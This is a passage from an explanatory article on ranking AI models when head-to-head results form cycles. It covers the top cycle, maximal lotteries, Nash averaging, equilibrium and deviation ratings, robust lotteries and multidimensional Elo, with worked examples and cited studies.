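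A new ranking rule is worth considering when many direct battles show a clear majority for the lower-ranked model. If C beats A in 60% of 1,000 direct battles but the leaderboard ranks A higher, noise can't plausibly explain C's majority, and a buyer choosing between the two should follow the direct result.

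## Reporting a set of winners, a lottery or several ratings

In the four-model table, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. A leaderboard can name A, B and C as joint winners, give each a share of first place, or give every model more than one rating, instead of forcing the three into an order.

### The top cycle and the uncovered set

The top cycle is the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. In the four-model table, it contains A, B and C. If one model beats all the others, the top cycle contains only that model.

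The uncovered set is stricter and contains only the models that no other model covers. One model covers another if it beats both that model and every model that model beats. A covers D, because A beats D and D beats none of the others. C beats A but doesn't cover it, because A beats B and C does not. Similarly, no model covers B or C, so the uncovered set is also A, B and C.

The top cycle and the uncovered set differ if D beats A. The top cycle then includes D, because A, B and C no longer all beat it. But C covers D, because C beats D and also beats A, the only model D beats, so the uncovered set is still A, B and C.

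The top cycle and the uncovered set both ignore the size of each majority, so one narrow result can change them greatly on a long leaderboard. Suppose 427 models follow a perfect order, except that the last model beats the first 51% of the time. The top cycle then contains all 427 models. The uncovered set contains three: the first, the second and the last. The second is included because it beats the last model and the first does not. The last is included because none of the models that beat it also beats the first.

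### A lottery that no rival beats

A maximal lottery gives every model a weight, taking into account the size of each majority. The weights come from a game in which two players each secretly pick a model, and a random user compares the two models' answers. The player whose model wins gets a dollar from the other. In a cycle, a player who always picks A loses money to an opponent who always picks C, so it is better to vary one's picks at random. The maximal lottery gives the probabilities for picking each model that no opponent can beat on average, which game theorists call an equilibrium strategy.

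The weights depend on the margins, meaning each model's win rate minus its loss rate. A beats B by 10 percentage points (55% to 45%), B beats C by 40 and C beats A by 20. Let a, b and c be the weights on A, B and C. The mix must break even against each of the three:

| Opponent picks | Average margin of the mix | Breaks even when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20c − 10b | b = 2c |
| B | 10a − 40c | a = 4c |
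| C | 40b − 20a | a = 2b |

The weights must add up to one, so A gets 4/7, B gets 2/7 and C gets 1/7. The mix beats D about 65% of the time, so D gets no weight.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) credits Germain Kreweras with the idea of maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically. A model that beats every other model gets all the weight. Normally only one maximal lottery exists, though exact ties can allow several.

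### Why A gets the most weight

Ranked pairs puts A third because it discards A's narrow win over B, while the lottery uses every result. B beats C by a wide margin, so a lottery that includes C must also include enough of A, the only model that beats B, to offset those losses. Since A beats B by 10 points and C loses to B by 40, the lottery breaks even against B when A has four times C's weight. In any three-model cycle, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

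The weights therefore don't measure strength. If B's win rate against C rose from 70% to 80% and nothing else changed, B's weight would fall from 29% to 22%, while A's would rise from 57% to 67%. B also has the best average win rate in the original table, at 65%, compared with 51% for A.

A company could use the weights by sending four-sevenths of its chats to A, two-sevenths to B and one-seventh to C. No rival model would then win more than half of its comparisons with the company's service. Someone who can use only one model learns much less from the weights. For most readers, "A, B and C share first place, and none of them beats both of the others" is more useful than a list of fractions.

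### Copies share one weight

If A's developer enters an identical copy of A, and the two versions have weights a₁ and a₂, the break-even condition against B becomes 10(a₁ + a₂) − 40c = 0. This condition, like the one against C, depends only on a₁ + a₂. The two versions therefore divide A's 4/7 between them, while B keeps 2/7 and C keeps 1/7. Under Copeland's rule, adding the same copy moved C into first place.

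Khalaf, Wang and colleagues prove in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) that this protection also covers inferior versions of a model. Adding variants that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' weights unchanged, so a developer can't lower rivals' weights by entering old versions of its model.

If the second version instead has the same win rates as A against B, C and D but beats A 51% of the time, it takes the whole 4/7 and A gets zero. Anyone who read a zero as a sign of weakness would rank A level with D.

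### Nash averaging

A rating against the mix shows that distinction. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a rating, the Nash average. It sets up nearly the same game but uses log-odds, which are proportional to leads on the Arena scale, instead of margins. If there are several equilibria, it uses the most even one, so exact copies get equal weights. Each model's rating is its average lead over the mix.

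For the four-model table, this gives weights of 58%, 28% and 14%, almost the same as before. A, B and C all have a rating of zero, and D's is about −110 points. If the table also included the slightly better version of A, the original would have no weight, but its rating would be only four points below zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the protection against copies with three programs in a cycle, each of which beats the next 99% of the time. All three have an average lead of zero. When they add a copy of the third program, the second program's average lead rises to 200 points and the first program's falls to −200, but the Nash averages stay at zero.

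They also applied the method to 54 Atari games and 20 competitors, including a human baseline. One player picked competitors, and the other picked the games that were hardest for them. The human tied for first with the best programs, which the researchers took as a sign that the usual set of games favours programs. But the second player concentrates on games where programs do badly, so the human could tie for first even if programs won on most games. The tie does show that programs still had serious weaknesses.

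Lanctot and colleagues object that a few tasks can decide the whole ranking, and that a method that ignores copies of a task cannot give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that their method takes control away from the user and depends on a diverse set of competitors.

The method is also useful for choosing opponents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used Nash averaging to choose a fixed panel for testing new teams in simulated football. It gave weight to three of ten existing teams, which had different styles and non-transitive results. A leaderboard that tests new models against one baseline could instead use a small panel chosen in the same way.

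### Repeated prompts

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends the protection to prompts. It describes a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model and try to get the better answer. A third player picks the prompt and earns more when one answer is clearly better than the other. The rebel gets the lowest possible score for picking the king's model. A model's rating is the average amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium.

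They tested this on the 500 ArenaHard prompts with 17 models. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared each pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgements. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself had done badly.

Before the researchers added any copies, the equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro was first in both. With 250 added prompts, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, so the researchers also tested copies with small random changes to their results. The equilibrium ranking then changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts.

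The researchers caution that the judge may have favoured its own answers, so Gemini's first place means little. The comparison between rating methods is more convincing, because both used the same judgements. The experiment added copies of prompts but not of models, although the theory covers both.

A harder problem is that a three-player game can have many equilibria with different ratings. In the two-player game behind the maximal lottery, any equilibrium is as safe as any other. In the three-player game, Liu and colleagues found 128 mixed equilibria, each with its own set of ratings. A common solution is to start from the most even mix and work towards an equilibrium, but copies of an option skew that mix towards it. With one copy of option A and ten of option B, an even mix puts 10/11 of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues therefore used a measure of evenness they call affinity entropy,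 which treats copies as a single option. The equilibrium it selected was the least risky of the 128 if the players failed to settle on the same one. Selecting that equilibrium is sensible, but selecting another could have produced a different ranking.

Whether a leaderboard should ignore repeated votes is also debatable, because repetition can reflect real demand as well as an attempt to hurt a rival. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring it goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their ratings also depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the best models, and these may not be the prompts most people send.

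Their best argument for doing it anyway is that ratings influence which models developers build. In a simulation that repeatedly added whichever new model would rank first, Elo led models to specialise in the skill most common among the initial prompts, while equilibrium ratings led them to keep improving across several skills.

### Four models tied for first

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose an equilibrium. Their method finds an arrangement in which the largest gain any player could make by switching is as small as possible. It fixes the ratings this determines, then repeats the process for the remaining options. The resulting ratings are unique, and adding copies of an option doesn't change them.

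They applied it to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, while Elo and simple averages separated the four. Each had different strengths. Claude, for example, was good at writing code and Gemini at summarising. Marris and colleagues argue that if no model is best at everything, it is better to group the leaders than to choose between them without further assumptions. This is reasonable for a general ranking, but the tie doesn't help a buyer who needs a model only for code.

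In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the equilibrium ratings from Liu and colleagues to a much larger set of results. They had eight AI models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify or deceive each other. The equilibrium ratings put the models in the same order as Elo, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, but they had narrower confidence intervals and showed how well each model played each role.

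The rules agreed because the full results contained no cycle. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each, so an operator with only that much data could have adopted a complicated method to handle cycles that were only noise.

### When a result crosses 50%

Lottery weights can jump when one close result changes sides. In the four-model table, the critical result is A's win over B:

| A's win rate against B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
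|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 50.5% | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| 49.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If A's measured win rate against B falls below 50%, B beats every other model and gets all the weight in the lottery. With 100 votes on each pair, this would happen by chance about one time in seven, even if A's true win rate were 55%.

The jump matters less to someone who uses the mix than to a developer whose model drops to zero. If a company used the weights in the second row when the third row was correct, B would beat its mix only 50.7% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that a mix that no rival beats under one set of win rates is nearly unbeatable under any similar set. Their ratings can still jump, and in one of their examples a tiny change in the results lowers a model's rating from zero to −260 points.

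The operator can make the published weights steadier by recomputing the lottery on many bootstrap samples of the votes and averaging the results. With 100 votes on each pair, the average weights for the table would be roughly 48% for A, 38% for B and 14% for C. The averaged mix is no longer unbeatable, but the best opponent would beat it only about 50.5% of the time.

An operator could also treat results that are too close to call as ties. If A and B tie, C drops out because nothing in the lottery makes up for its heavy loss to B, and the most even lottery gives A and B half each. The operator could also smooth the game by letting players sometimes pick slightly worse models, so that weights change gradually. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this kind of smoothing removes the protection against copies.

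None of these remedies does much to rank clear runners-up. If the first model truly beats the second 51% of the time and beats everyone else by more, it gets all the weight, and the second gets zero, the same as the last. A Nash average would show the second only seven Elo points behind. Another solution is to repeat the lottery. Every model with some weight goes into the top group, and the game is solved again for the rest. In the four-model table, the first group would be A, B and C, and the second would be D alone.

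Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used repeated lotteries to rank 28 two-model teams in Werewolf. The data lacked 48% of the possible comparisons between teams, and the method sorted the teams into only six groups. The researchers concluded that the data could not separate the teams within a group. Elo gave the same teams ratings from 0 to 231, which looks more precise than the data support.

A lottery can also give weight to the wrong model when comparisons are missing, because the usual calculation treats two models that never met as tied. Suppose a new model E has beaten D and faced no one else. The calculation counts E as tied with A, B and C, so a lottery that puts all its weight on E is unbeaten. Like the voting rules, lotteries are safest for a small group of models in which every pair has been compared.

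### When the mix of voters changes

A shift in who votes can cause the same kind of jump. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 49% of votes come from English speakers, models 1 and 3 each get 49.5% of the weight. If 51% do, model 1 gets all the weight.

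Their solution, the robust lottery, chooses the mix of models with the best worst-case result over a range of possible voter shares. If English speakers could make up anywhere from 0% to 100% of voters, the robust lottery puts two-thirds of the weight on model 1 and one-third on model 2. No rival then wins more than 60% of its comparisons with the mix in either language. Model 1 alone would lose 80% of its comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers.

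Khalaf and colleagues tried both methods on votes released by Arena, grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When allowing for the widest range of voter shares, the robust lottery divided the weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes fell from about 6% to about 2%. Performance also improved in the languages where it had been weakest and dropped modestly in those where it had been strongest.

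This suits a company that serves many languages with several models, but it is a poor guide for a company with only English-speaking users, who would get somewhat lower quality for the sake of users the company doesn't have. The operator also has to choose the groups, and a group with few votes can look like the worst case just because of noise.

### Adding a cyclic term to Elo

Sets and lotteries don't predict the result of a particular matchup. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo does. In its simplest form, each model has an ordinary rating r and two extra numbers, u and v. On the points scale, the formula is

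lead of i over j = r_i − r_j + (u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j)

The part in brackets is the cyclic term. It changes sign when i and j swap places, so the two models' predicted win rates still add up to 100%. In the 60% cycle, each model leads the next by 70 points. The formula reproduces this exactly if all three have the same r and the following extra numbers:

| Model | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
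| B | 0 | 70 |
| C | −1 | −70 |

A's lead over B is 1 × 70 − 0 × 0, or 70 points. The same calculation gives B a 70-point lead over C and C a 70-point lead over A. More pairs of extra numbers can describe more complicated cycles.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the simplest form on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Their total prediction error fell from 0.85 to 0.35, which means the typical error in a win rate fell from about 11 percentage points to about five. Another measure, the log loss, fell from 1.41 to 1.27. The improvement was clearest for three programs that formed a cycle:

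| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups, and the extended version picked the right one every time.

Some of this gain comes from having more numbers to adjust. Eight programs form 28 pairs. Elo describes them with seven free numbers, since only differences between ratings matter. The extended version has 18. For the top six models on a leaderboard, it would have 12 free numbers for 15 pairs, which leaves little evidence to check the fit. When a pair has few votes, the extra numbers can easily fit noise. This may be why a method with several numbers per model predicted Chatbot Arena's votes slightly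 worse than Elo in tests by Tang and colleagues.

An operator can guard against this by fitting the ratings to part of the votes and keeping the cyclic term only if it improves predictions for the rest. A penalty on large values of u and v also helps by keeping predictions close to the ordinary scores unless there is strong evidence of a cycle. A site can't sort models with three numbers each into one list without discarding the cyclic term, so it would do better to let users pick two models and see the predicted win rate.
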